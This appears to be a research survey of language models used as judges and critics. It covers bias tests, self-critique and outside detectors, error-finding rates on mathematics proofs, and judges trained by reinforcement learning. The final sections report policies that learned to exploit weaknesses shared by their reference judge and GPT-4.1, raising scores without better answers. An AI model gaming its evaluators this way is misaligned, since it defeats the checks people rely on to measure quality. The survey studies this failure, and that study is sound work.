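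In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found larger effects in newer judges. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B on seven biases, with 500 cases for each. In their test of authority bias, the wrong answer cites an invented source while the right answer is plain. For example, one wrong answer cites a 2021 paper for the claim that phones die if they charge past 100%. In two other tests, the wrong answer sounds more confident or has more professional formatting.

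The table averages the results for the three judges. It gives accuracy in per cent for every bias except position, where it gives the share of verdicts that stay the same when the order of the answers is swapped. In the last two columns, the judge reconsiders its verdict after reading an analysis written by either an outside detector or the judge itself.

| Bias | Standard prompt | Warning | Outside detector | Self-critique |
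|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 88.5 | 88.3 | 94.8 | 95.3 |
| Position | 83.7 | 85.3 | 72.9 | 85.9 |
| False majority | 91.3 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 95.5 |
| Emotional tone | 83.8 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 87.2 |
| Fake authority | 67.0 | 82.7 | 73.5 | 77.5 |
| Confident wording | 94.7 | 97.1 | 94.0 | 97.3 |
| Formatting | 94.7 | 94.1 | 92.5 | 97.1 |

The warning helped most against fake authority, raising Gemma's accuracy from 51.0% to 74.8% and Claude's from 78.8% to 90.6%. The standard prompt already asked the judge to avoid any bias and be objective, so the gain came from describing the bias.

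The warning had no effect on length bias on average, as in the 2025 test with the same kind of problem. In these mathematics problems, the right answer is only a number and the wrong one is a complete worked solution. Even when warned not to prefer the longer answer, the judge still has to work out which number is right.

Part of the gain against fake authority may come from the judge marking down any answer with a citation, because the test always attached the citation to the wrong answer. Lukassen and colleagues suspected the same of typed decision models. The warning told the judge to ignore citations, not to distrust them, but accuracy on this test cannot show which the judge did. Yin and colleagues also report no results for the same answers without the citations. Gemma's 51.0% is close to guessing and may partly reflect a lack of factual knowledge.

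Warnings fail against some cues. In the experiment with random earlier scores, Kapetanovic and colleagues told the judge to disregard the information about the previous attempt, and separately asked it to use a chain of thought. Neither reduced the drop in scores, but they tested this on only one combination of judge and task. In a classification task with real company data, a wrong earlier label changed about 10% of the verdicts that had been correct, but the warning improved accuracy.

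### The outside detector and self-critique

The outside detector in the comparison, from Yang, Bao and colleagues, is a small reasoning model that reads the answers and the judge's verdict and decides whether a bias influenced the verdict. If it finds one, the judge receives the detector's analysis and decides again.

To train it, Yang and colleagues gave judges a neutral and a biased version of the same cases. They labelled a verdict as biased if the judge was right on the neutral version and wrong on the biased one. A larger reasoning model explained each case, and the researchers kept about 1,670 explanations that reached the correct label. The training covered biases related to length, position, false majorities and emotional tone.

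The detector's largest gains, like those from the examples on Truthy-DPO, are larger than removing a bias could produce. With the 8B detector, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the biased version of the length test rose from 20.2% to 92.0%, but the judge was right on both versions in only 44.0% of the cases. Since it was wrong on the biased version in 8%, its accuracy on the neutral version, where the answers had similar lengths, was at most 52%, far below its accuracy on the biased one.

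The detector either solved the mathematics problems for the judge or relied on the right answer always being the shorter one. Yang and colleagues found that detectors they trained on labels without explanations tended to treat the shorter answer as correct. The content of the analysis mattered, because GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.4% with only the detector's label, and to 91.2% with the whole analysis.

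Yin and colleagues emphasise that the detector does not transfer well to new biases. For fake authority, confident wording and formatting, it lowered accuracy in five of nine combinations of judge and bias. It did the most harm, however, on position bias, which it was trained on. Gemma gave the same verdict in both orders 83.7% of the time without the detector and 60.4% with it.

Self-critique uses the judge itself in place of the detector. The judge first gives a verdict without an explanation, then receives a definition of the bias, analyses whether that bias affected the verdict, and decides again. This improved the result in 20 of the 21 combinations. The exception was position bias in gpt-oss-120b, where consistency fell from 80.0% to 78.2%.

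To test whether a judge defends its own verdict when critiquing it, Yin and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 in some runs that the verdict came from a different model. The results differed by at most 0.8 percentage points, so there was little sign of self-preference in the critique. The researchers did not compare self-critique with a second look that never mentions bias. Since the standard prompt forbids an explanation, part of the gain from self-critique may come from writing out an analysis, particularly on mathematics problems.

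Self-critique was less effective than a warning against fake authority. Of the 106 cases that Claude first got wrong, self-critique corrected 28 and the warning corrected 62. In one case that self-critique failed to correct, the question was what link Wakefield's paper on autism in the *Lancet* confirmed. One answer hesitantly said that there is no link between the vaccine and autism, and the other said that the paper documented one. Claude chose the second. In its critique, Claude recognised that the paper was fraudulent but concluded that its choice was unbiased because that answer addressed the question more directly. A warning beforehand avoids this kind of justification because Claude has not yet chosen an answer.

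### Remedies that do not need to name the bias

Solved examples of a trap, specific warnings and the usual form of self-critique all require someone to know which bias to expect, and the hand-written plans in PlanJudge may too. A judge may face a cue that nobody thought of, so it matters whether more general remedies also work.

Yin and colleagues tested two general self-critique prompts on Claude Opus 4.6. Averaged over the seven biases, the model scored 91.2% with the standard prompt and 94.4% with a self-critique prompt that named the relevant bias. It scored 93.0% when the prompt asked only about "any systematic bias" and 93.3% when the prompt listed all seven biases without saying which applied, so both general prompts kept more than half of the gain. Most of the gain from the "any systematic bias" prompt came from position and emotional tone. On length bias, that prompt added less than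 1 point, compared with almost 5 for the specific one.

The general request for self-reflection that Wang and colleagues tested raised average accuracy under a false majority by 10 points on Truthy-DPO and 8 on chemistry. Reasoning-tuned judges gained 12 points against false majorities on Truthy-DPO, and ordinary judges gained 8. The two groups gained almost exactly the same amount against false majorities on chemistry and against fake authority on both datasets. These averages do not support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the request is particularly effective for reasoning-tuned judges.

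Other methods change the procedure without mentioning bias. Soumik tested nine methods, including a simple baseline prompt, on five judges. The others include step-by-step analysis, a list of criteria, a reference answer, and votes from one or several models. None warns about a named bias or is built on solved examples. One method judges each pair twice, with the answers swapped, and records a tie if the verdicts conflict. A "combined" method adds criteria and step-by-step analysis to that swap. The table shows percentage agreement with human verdicts on 400 MT-Bench pairs and about 200 LLMBar pairs for the baseline, the swap and the combined method, in that order.

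| Judge | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0, 66.7, 65.5 | 83.5, 76.0, 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0, 58.8, 69.5 | 74.0, 70.0, 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0, 66.5, 65.7 | 73.4, 62.3, 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0, 68.0, 69.5 | 66.5, 60.0, 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5, 68.2, 71.0 | 80.0, 78.5, 81.0 |

The swap slightly improved agreement for every judge on MT-Bench and lowered it for every judge on LLMBar. The treatment of ties explains this better than position bias, which the judges barely showed when both answers were identical. People called a tie on 24% of the MT-Bench pairs, while every LLMBar pair has a better answer. Turning contradictory verdicts into ties can therefore raise agreement on MT-Bench but can only lower it on LLMBar.

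With the combined method, Claude called fewer ties on MT-Bench than before, so ties cannot explain its large gain there. Step-by-step analysis alone produced more than half of that gain. The combined method's gains for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash also have the strongest statistical support, since they remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

A method can improve agreement with people and still strengthen a bias. Soumik also gave the judges 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, and subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one. With the combined method, this difference rose for four of the five judges, including from −0.04 to 0.28 for GPT-4o and from −0.12 to 0.14 for Claude. Step-by-step analysis alone had a similar but smaller effect on the same four. Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench rose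 by 11.5 points with the combined method, while its slight preference for shorter answers became a slight preference for padded ones.

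## Critics that check a worked answer for errors

Reasoning-tuned critics find far more errors than ordinary models, but most critics are still too lenient, especially when a strong model made the mistake. A few recent models also object to many correct solutions.

A judge can pick the better of two solutions without knowing what is wrong with the other. A critic sees a single solution and has to say whether it contains an error and, if so, where. It can miss a real error, report one that does not exist, or notice that something is wrong but identify the wrong step. In an example from *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026), a solution went wrong at step 2, with a false claim about how many days were left in the month, but a tutoring program based on GPT-4 placed the first error at step 5.

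### Misses and false alarms

Two rates describe how often a critic accepts what it should reject, and the reverse:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{wrong solutions accepted}}{\text{all wrong solutions}}, \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{\text{right solutions rejected}}{\text{all right solutions}}.$$

Accuracy mixes the two. If $w$ is the share of solutions that are wrong, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

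$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - wm - (1-w)f.$$

Suppose that 10 of 100 solutions are wrong. A critic that accepts everything is 90% accurate, although it misses every error. A critic that catches 8 of the 10 wrong solutions and rejects 10 of the 90 right ones is only 88% accurate. Many benchmarks therefore use the harmonic mean of the two success rates,

$$\text{balanced F1} = \frac{2(1-m)(1-f)}{(1-m)+(1-f)},$$

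which is zero for the first critic and 84% for the second.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using AI agents for economic theory, considers misses more dangerous than false alarms, because a flawed lemma that both the author and the critic accept would go unnoticed. It describes false alarms, such as demands for unnecessary generality, as a burden on the human who has to sort through them.

Researchers knew about this trade-off before reasoning-tuned models existed. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models of several sizes to criticise summaries. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques and, on most tasks, were better at criticising their own work, even though its flaws were harder to find. Even large models seemed able to detect some flaws that they did not mention in their critiques.

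*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) presents CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to find bugs in code, including bugs that people had inserted on purpose. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also invented some. The researchers could adjust how many problems it listed, and longer lists contained more real bugs and more invented ones. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones.

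### Showing the judge the author's reasoning

A worked solution gives a critic more to check than an answer alone, but it can also be persuasive. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* tests which effect is stronger. Judges saw an answer either with or without the reasoning that led to it, and answered "certain" if they were sure it was correct and "uncertain" if not.

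The table covers 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions (NQ) dataset. Qwen3-32B wrote the answers, and 35.6% of them were right. Each cell gives the percentage without the reasoning, then with it. The miss and false alarm rates are recalculated from the study's figures, which are shares of all answers.

| Judge | Answers accepted | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.8, 93.6 | 57, 91 | 24, 1 |
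| GLM-4-32B | 86.0, 92.8 | 80, 90 | 4, 2 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 36.6, 82.2 | 23, 75 | 38, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 51.8, 56.8 | 32, 38 | 13, 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 61.2, 52.6 | 48, 39 | 15, 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.8, 8.8 | 2, 2 | 71, 79 |

Qwen3-8B accepted nearly every answer when the reasoning was included. GPT-4o changed little, and DeepSeek-V3.1 became more critical. Claude's very high false alarm rate is partly due to the prompt, since a cautious judge can output "uncertain" for an answer it does not judge to be wrong. The change within each row is therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

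Reasoning training did not protect GLM-4-Z1-32B, the reasoning-tuned counterpart of GLM-4-32B. Its miss rate more than tripled, although it stayed below that of GLM-4-32B. However, the prompt told every judge to give only its verdict, so the model could not write out its reasoning. Its miss rate might have risen less if it had been able to.

One of the study's examples suggests how the reasoning misleads a judge. When asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video is, Qwen3-8B first placed the song on the wrong album, then gave a coherent explanation that ended with the wrong name. Weak judges accepted the answer. A judge that lacks the relevant facts can only check whether the explanation is coherent.

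Reasoning from a more capable model can also mislead strong judges. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, seeing its reasoning raised GPT-4o's miss rate from 17% to 87% and Claude's from 12% to 63%.

On easy mathematics, the same effect can look like an improvement. Qwen3-32B got 21 of 500 grade-school problems wrong. When Qwen3-8B judged the answers without seeing the reasoning, it accepted 11 of the 21 wrong answers and rejected 81 right ones. Seeing the reasoning raised its accuracy from 81.6% to 95.6%, because it rejected only one right answer, but it also accepted all 21 wrong ones. On a set of harder problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, seeing the reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9%.

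### Injected sentences and injected errors

The answers came from Qwen3-8B, and 44.8% of them were correct. To find out what the judges respond to, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, for example that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. In other versions, they made one or more of these statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100.

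The irrelevant statements alone, placed at the start of the reasoning, reduced GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 48.6% to 18.4% and Qwen3-8B's from 91.0% to 61.0%. Placed at the end, they reduced the rates only to 39.2% and 86.0%. Making one statement false lowered both judges' acceptance rates by a few more points, and further false statements had no consistent effect. Llama 3.1 8B's acceptance rate hardly changed with any version.

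The study concludes that both fluency and factual accuracy influence the judges. But a judge that rejects more answers in this test is not necessarily better at finding errors, because the inserted text was irrelevant to the answer. GPT-4o accepted 18.4% of the answers, so it must have rejected at least 59% of the correct ones. A better test would put the error in a step that the conclusion depends on.

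In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct proofs for six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and introduced errors, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, that should each make the proof lose specific points under the marking scheme. Experts then graded the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7. Two experts came within one point of each other on 85% of the proofs, and they agreed with each other more closely than any of the 20 models tested agreed with the expert grades.

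### Why strong models' errors are harder to find

An injected error may be easier to spot than a natural one, because the rest of the solution was not written to support it. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied natural errors by having 15 models check one another's solutions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The critics missed more errors when a stronger model had written the solution. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B missed 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model that wrote solutions sometimes got wrong, so the stronger models' errors were not simply on harder problems.

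Solutions written by weak models more often contained contradictions or arithmetic mistakes, which a critic can notice without solving the problem. Strong models tended to overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there. A larger critic helped little with such errors. GPT-4o was not much better than Qwen2.5-7B at filtering a strong model's solutions.

False alarms depended more on how hard the problem was. Critics often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so a critic that made a mistake would reject a correct solution. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false alarms came with a mistake in its own solution. Two Qwen3 models in thinking mode also had more false alarms on harder problems and missed more errors in solutions by stronger authors. Unlike ordinary critics, they consistently missed fewer errors on easier problems.

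*From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), by Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, had earlier found a similar effect in pairwise comparison, using mathematics problems where exactly one of two answers was right. Judges tended to choose the answer from the generally stronger model. When the weaker model had the right answer, the judges' accuracy was often below 20%. Simple stylistic patterns could predict 70% to 75% of the verdicts, so Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincingly.

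Style may not be the whole explanation. A problem that a strong model gets wrong and a weak one gets right may contain something that misleads capable models in particular. It could also mislead a capable judge, much as a judge may repeat its own mistakes when it judges its own solution.

### What reasoning training and size add

ProcessBench is a set of 3,400 mathematics solutions in which the critic must identify the first wrong paragraph or report that there is none. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare critics that read the whole solution once, read it eight times and take a majority vote, or check each step in a separate call. Solutions had 7.6 steps on average, so voting and step-by-step checking used about the same amount of computation. The table gives balanced F1 scores.

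| Critic | One reading | Eight votes | Separate steps | Separate steps with votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.0 | not tested | 60.0 | not tested |
| Qwen 7B distilled from R1 | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| Qwen 32B distilled from R1 | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Reasoning training made the largest difference. The distilled 32B model scored 30 points more than the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B and beat the ordinary Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 61.2. Larger distilled models still scored higher, but when the 7B model checked each step separately and used votes, it came close to the 32B model's score from a single reading. With the same method, the 32B model outscored a 72B model trained specifically to check steps, which reached 78.3.

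When Kim and colleagues used critics to select whole solutions, checking separate steps let fewer wrong solutions through than one overall verdict, but it also rejected more right ones. Each step is another chance for a false alarm. If a critic wrongly rejects a sound step with probability $f$, and its errors are independent, it rejects a correct solution of $n$ steps with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

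For $f = 0.02$ and eight steps, this is 15%.

### Checking proofs by frontier models

ProcessBench contains solutions by fairly weak models, and high scores on it do not carry over to harder material. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems. Human experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps and found 780 wrong. The specialised 72B model scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same kind of task in Hard2Verify.

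The table gives error rates for single steps, in per cent. They are calculated from the two averages that Pandit and colleagues report for each critic. The larger error rate is assumed to be the miss rate because the critics are generally too lenient.

| Critic | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 62 | 7 |
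| Qwen3-14B, thinking | 63 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 64 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 52 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 6 |

The ordinary 70B and 72B models accepted almost everything. Among the Qwen3 models in thinking mode, the 32B model did about as well as the 8B model, but the 235B model did better. Pandit and colleagues note that the critics that catch more errors are roughly those better at solving hard problems, and suggest that a critic may need some minimum solving ability.

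Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased balanced F1 from 60 to 71 for gpt-oss-20b and from 61 to 75 for gpt-oss-120b. But majority votes over 4 to 16 low-effort attempts by gpt-oss-20b were no better than a single attempt. Pandit and colleagues argue that a proof has to be checked in sequence, and that many quick attempts cannot replace this. The attempts may also share a lenient bias, which a majority vote would strengthen. The votes in the ProcessBench experiment came from long reasoning, so more of them may have been correct.

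### Strict and lenient critics in 2026

By mid-2026, frontier models differed widely in how strict they were as critics. For *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), Kong, Wu and colleagues had experts check 888 undergraduate- and doctoral-level proofs written by language models. The experts separated errors that invalidate a proof from easily repaired slips. The table's middle column also counts a rejection as a miss if the critic's reasons did not match the experts' analysis. All figures are percentages.

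| Critic | Miss rate | Miss rate, with reasons checked | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 26.7 | 44.9 | 21.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4 | 44.2 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0 | 60.9 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1 | 65.0 | 3.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3 | 68.0 | 4.8 |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro missed about half as many errors as Claude Opus 4.8, but rejected around six times as many valid proofs. GPT-5.5 gave inadequate reasons for about a quarter of its correct rejections. These rates would probably be lower on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which an automatic critic had given conflicting verdicts.

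Nearly all of GPT-5.5's false alarms came from excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a gap. Some of the same objections might be correct under the standard in *Hard2Verify*, which counts a step without enough justification as wrong.

On 31 doctoral-level problems, the models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. They also tended to accept fewer valid proofs, with a correlation of −0.49, but with only eleven models this could be chance. Raising GPT-5.5 from its second-highest to its highest effort setting increased its score for writing undergraduate proofs from 53.3 to 64.5 but did not help it as a critic, since its miss and false alarm rates each changed by only half a point.

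Kong and colleagues also trained a 35B critic on expert annotations, rewarding it for sound reasons as well as correct verdicts. They then had it check each proof eight times and accept the proof only if all eight checks did. With independent errors, $k$ such checks would have

$$\text{miss rate} = m^k, \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = 1-(1-f)^k.$$

On 94 proofs left out of the training, the critic's miss rate was 23.0% and its false alarm rate 18.6% before this rule. With the rule, the miss rate fell to 15.0% and the false alarm rate rose to 20.6%. If the eight checks had been independent, they would have missed almost nothing and rejected 81% of the valid proofs, so they must usually have reached the same verdict. This agreement kept the rule from rejecting most valid proofs, but it also means that further checks by the same critic would probably find few of the remaining errors.

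## Judges trained to reason, and models trained on their verdicts

Reinforcement learning that rewards a judge for correct verdicts can make it more accurate and, with suitable training data, harder to mislead. But a judge's score on a fixed test is a poor predictor of how well it will work as a reward for training another model. Judges that reason before giving a verdict appear to work much better for this purpose, but models trained on their scores have earned high scores by exploiting weaknesses that several judges share.

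### Rewarding correct verdicts

The training uses pairs of answers that already have a label saying which is better. The judge reads a pair and writes its reasoning and verdict several times over, and a program compares each verdict with the label to give a reward $r_i$. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, each attempt then gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

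and training makes attempts with a positive weight more likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same weight, so the reasoning gets credit for the verdict it led to, whatever it contains.

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in this way. The training pairs came from JudgeLM, a set of 100,000 examples with scores from GPT-4. The judge scores each answer from 1 to 10, and its reward has four parts.

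| Part | Points |
|---|---|
| Format | 1 if correct, −0.5 for scores off the scale, −1 for severe errors |
| Order of the scores | 2 if it matches GPT-4's, otherwise −1.5 |
| Closeness | 1 if both scores match GPT-4's, 0.6 if the order is right and they are off by at most 2 points in total |
| Confidence | 0.2 if the order is right and the gap is at least as wide as GPT-4's |

If GPT-4 gave scores of 8 and 5, a judge that writes 8 and 4 receives a reward of 3.8, and one that writes 5 and 8 receives −0.5. The reward does not depend on the content of the reasoning.

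On PandaLM, which has human labels, the 7B judge agreed with people on 78.3% of pairs. The same model agreed on 64.0% without training and on 73.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on the JudgeLM data. Chen and colleagues report that their judge outperforms DeepSeek-R1, which is true of its F1 score, a measure combining precision and recall (75.1 against 72.5), but R1 agreed with people slightly more often, on 78.7% of pairs. A bonus for reasoning longer than 120 tokens lowered the judge's F1 score to 71.3 and left its agreement unchanged.

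The training also raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places, from 77.1% to 84.5%. All of this gain came from fewer flips towards the first answer, which fell from 13.0% to 5.4% of pairs, while flips towards the second stayed at about 10%. The judge therefore went from a slight net preference for the first position to a somewhat larger one for the second, although Chen and colleagues describe the result as more balanced.

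### Adding misleading cues to the training data

Zhou and colleagues, whose trained judges were also used to compare model sizes, train directly against bias. For each training pair, GPT-4o writes extra answers that look plausible but contain a subtle error and prominently display a biasing feature, such as confident wording. For position and bandwagon bias, the researchers instead change the order of the answers or the text around them. GPT-4o then checks that the good answer is still better, which removed 11.9% of the new examples.

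The judge first learns to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 examples per bias. Reinforcement learning then gives it a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and a penalty of 0.5 for a wrong format. The table shows the results, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-7B on JudgeBiasBench. Sensitivity is again the share of correct verdicts that become wrong when the cue appears.

| Training | Accuracy without cues | Accuracy with cues | Sensitivity |
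|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 |
| Imitation only | 72.8 | 60.8 | 26.4 |
| Both stages, ordinary pairs | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
| Both stages, with misleading examples | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |

Reinforcement learning accounted for most of the reduction in sensitivity, and training on the misleading examples halved what remained. Compared with the same training on ordinary pairs, it also lowered the judge's scores on four general benchmarks by between 0.7 and 3.7 points.

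The judge may have learned to vote against the cues instead of ignoring them. A judge that ignored them would be right about 72% of the time with or without them, but this one's accuracy rose to 77.4% with them. The cues must have changed about 8% of all verdicts from right to wrong and 13% from wrong to right, so they corrected nearly half of the judge's original mistakes. In the training data and most of the tests, the cue favours the worse answer, so voting against it would improve accuracy. Other judges may have done the same after seeing solved examples of false majorities.

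### What a reward for verdicts leaves open

A judge can easily pick the better of two answers by luck. If it finds the real difference in 60% of pairs and guesses in the rest, it is right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts are guesses. Training reinforces the reasoning behind those guesses as strongly as the reasoning behind the other correct verdicts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, contrast this with mathematics, where a right answer usually implies sound working because so many answers are possible. They compared judges' criticisms with those of human annotators on HelpSteer3, a set of answer pairs with written human feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed criticism with 26% of its correct verdicts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so with 34%.

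Training a judge only to give correct verdicts can make its reasons worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split human feedback into separate points and measured how many of them a judge's reasons matched. The match fell from 25.1% to 21.1% when the reward was for correct verdicts only, and rose to 37.2% when the reward also required matching reasons. The two judges earned almost the same reward for their verdicts during training, so the difference in their reasons could not be seen from that reward. In the judge trained on verdicts alone, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

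A judge's stated reasons may not be what caused its verdict, as the experiments with false labels showed, so bad reasons do not prove that the verdict had a bad basis. But rewarding the reasons as well as the verdicts raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on JudgeBench to 79.1%, compared with 70.0% when only the verdicts were rewarded.

Rewarding only the verdict may be enough to train sound reasoning when the judge can hardly reach the right verdict without careful checking. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge that labels each step of a solution and then the whole solution, but is rewarded only for the final label. If getting that label right depends on following the steps, training will favour reasoning that follows them. This argument applies better to worked solutions than to a choice between two pleasant replies.

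### Training models on a judge's scores

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested what happens when reasoning and non-reasoning judges supply the reward for training other models. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge and treated its scores as correct. It ran at high reasoning effort and scored, on a scale of 0 to 9, answers to a broad mix of instructions, producing about 164,000 training examples.

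The researchers then tuned Qwen3 models to imitate the reference judge. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to reproduce the reference judge's reasoning as well as its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81},$$

where $s$ is the reference score and $\hat{s}$ the judge's own. An invalid score earned −1. Missing by one point costs only about 0.01, and missing by three costs 0.11. This second stage mostly taught the judges to produce well-formed outputs, reducing the share of malformed ones from between 5% and 10% to less than 1%.

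Finally, three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) learned to answer about 117,000 other instructions, with a tuned judge's scores as their reward. Models trained this way are called policies. The reference judge regularly scored the policies' answers to 1,000 separate test instructions.

Before this training, Liu and colleagues measured how well each tuned judge agreed with the reference judge on 738 answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha,

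$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}},$$

which they multiply by 100, so that 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Tuning raised the 14B non-reasoning judge from 41.7 to 87.8. The tuned reasoning judges reached 85.9 at 4B and 89.3 at 8B. Going by these figures, one would expect the 14B non-reasoning judge to be a slightly better reward than the 4B reasoning judge.

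### Similar agreement, opposite results

In training, the 4B reasoning judge did far better than the non-reasoning judges. Most policies trained on non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the reference judge fell sharply. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed this fall and let the reference scores peak higher, but neither larger judges nor a penalty for drifting too far from the original model prevented it.

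Policies trained on the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also got nearly perfect scores from their own judges, but their scores from the reference judge rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. But policies trained on the 1.7B reasoning judge eventually got worse by the reference judge's standard, although less severely than those trained on the 1.7B non-reasoning judge.

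Pairwise judges showed the same contrast. After tuning, an 8B reasoning judge matched 94.8% of the reference judge's verdicts, compared with 90.0% for a non-reasoning one. Again, only the policy trained on the reasoning judge's verdicts continued to do well under the reference judge. Liu and colleagues tested this on a smaller scale because training took about six times as long.

A test on a fixed set of answers can miss a flaw in a judge that training will expose. Suppose a judge greatly overrates a kind of answer that a policy initially writes once in 10,000 attempts. A test with 738 answers has only about a 7% chance of including one. In training, with eight attempts at each of 117,000 instructions, the policy would write about 94 of them in a single pass through the data at that initial rate. The rate will rise, because each one gets a high reward, which makes the policy more likely to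 write another.

### Why a higher score did not mean better answers

When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the policies had learned to write answers that the reference judge overrated. One Llama policy used the same strategy in more than 100 outputs they inspected. The researchers revised the reference judge's instructions several times to expose the problem, but the judge still gave the outputs high scores.

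GPT-4.1 had the same weakness as the reference judge. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that GPT-4.1 judges, the same Llama policy scored 89.6%, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3. The benchmark uses different instructions and compares responses in pairs instead of scoring them, so the strategy also worked outside the setting in which the policy learned it. A Llama policy trained on the pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%.

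A simple model helps explain the contrast between the two kinds of judge. Let $q$ be the real quality of an answer, $e$ the amount by which the reference judge overrates it, and $d$ any further overrating by the tuned judge. Then

$$\text{reference score} = q + e, \qquad \text{training reward} = q + e + d.$$

A policy can earn more reward by raising any of the three terms. With non-reasoning judges, $d$ was apparently the easiest to raise, so the reward grew while the reference score fell. The reasoning judges had copied the reference judge's way of reasoning, which probably left them with fewer errors of their own. The policies trained on their verdicts instead raised $e$, which the reference judge cannot distinguish from $q$. In this view, reasoning made the tuned judges copy the reference judge more closely, including its weaknesses. The experiment does not show that reasoning made them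 better at judging quality.

### What the advantage depended on

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out which part of the training mattered. The last column of the table shows how the reference judge scored the policies.

| Tuned judge | Agreement | Policies' reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | fell |
| 4B, reasoning from reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | fell |
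| 8B, reasoning from reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | fell |
| 8B, copied reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | fell |
| 8B, copied reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | better than low effort, below high effort |
| 4B, copied reasoning, high effort | 85.9 | rose strongly |
| 8B, copied reasoning, high effort | 89.3 | rose strongly |

Copying the reference judge's reasoning was essential. The two 4B reasoning judges differ by less than one point in agreement, but only the one that had copied the reasoning led to policies that the reference judge rated highly. The result therefore implies less about judges like JudgeLRM, which learn to reason only from a reward for verdicts and scores.

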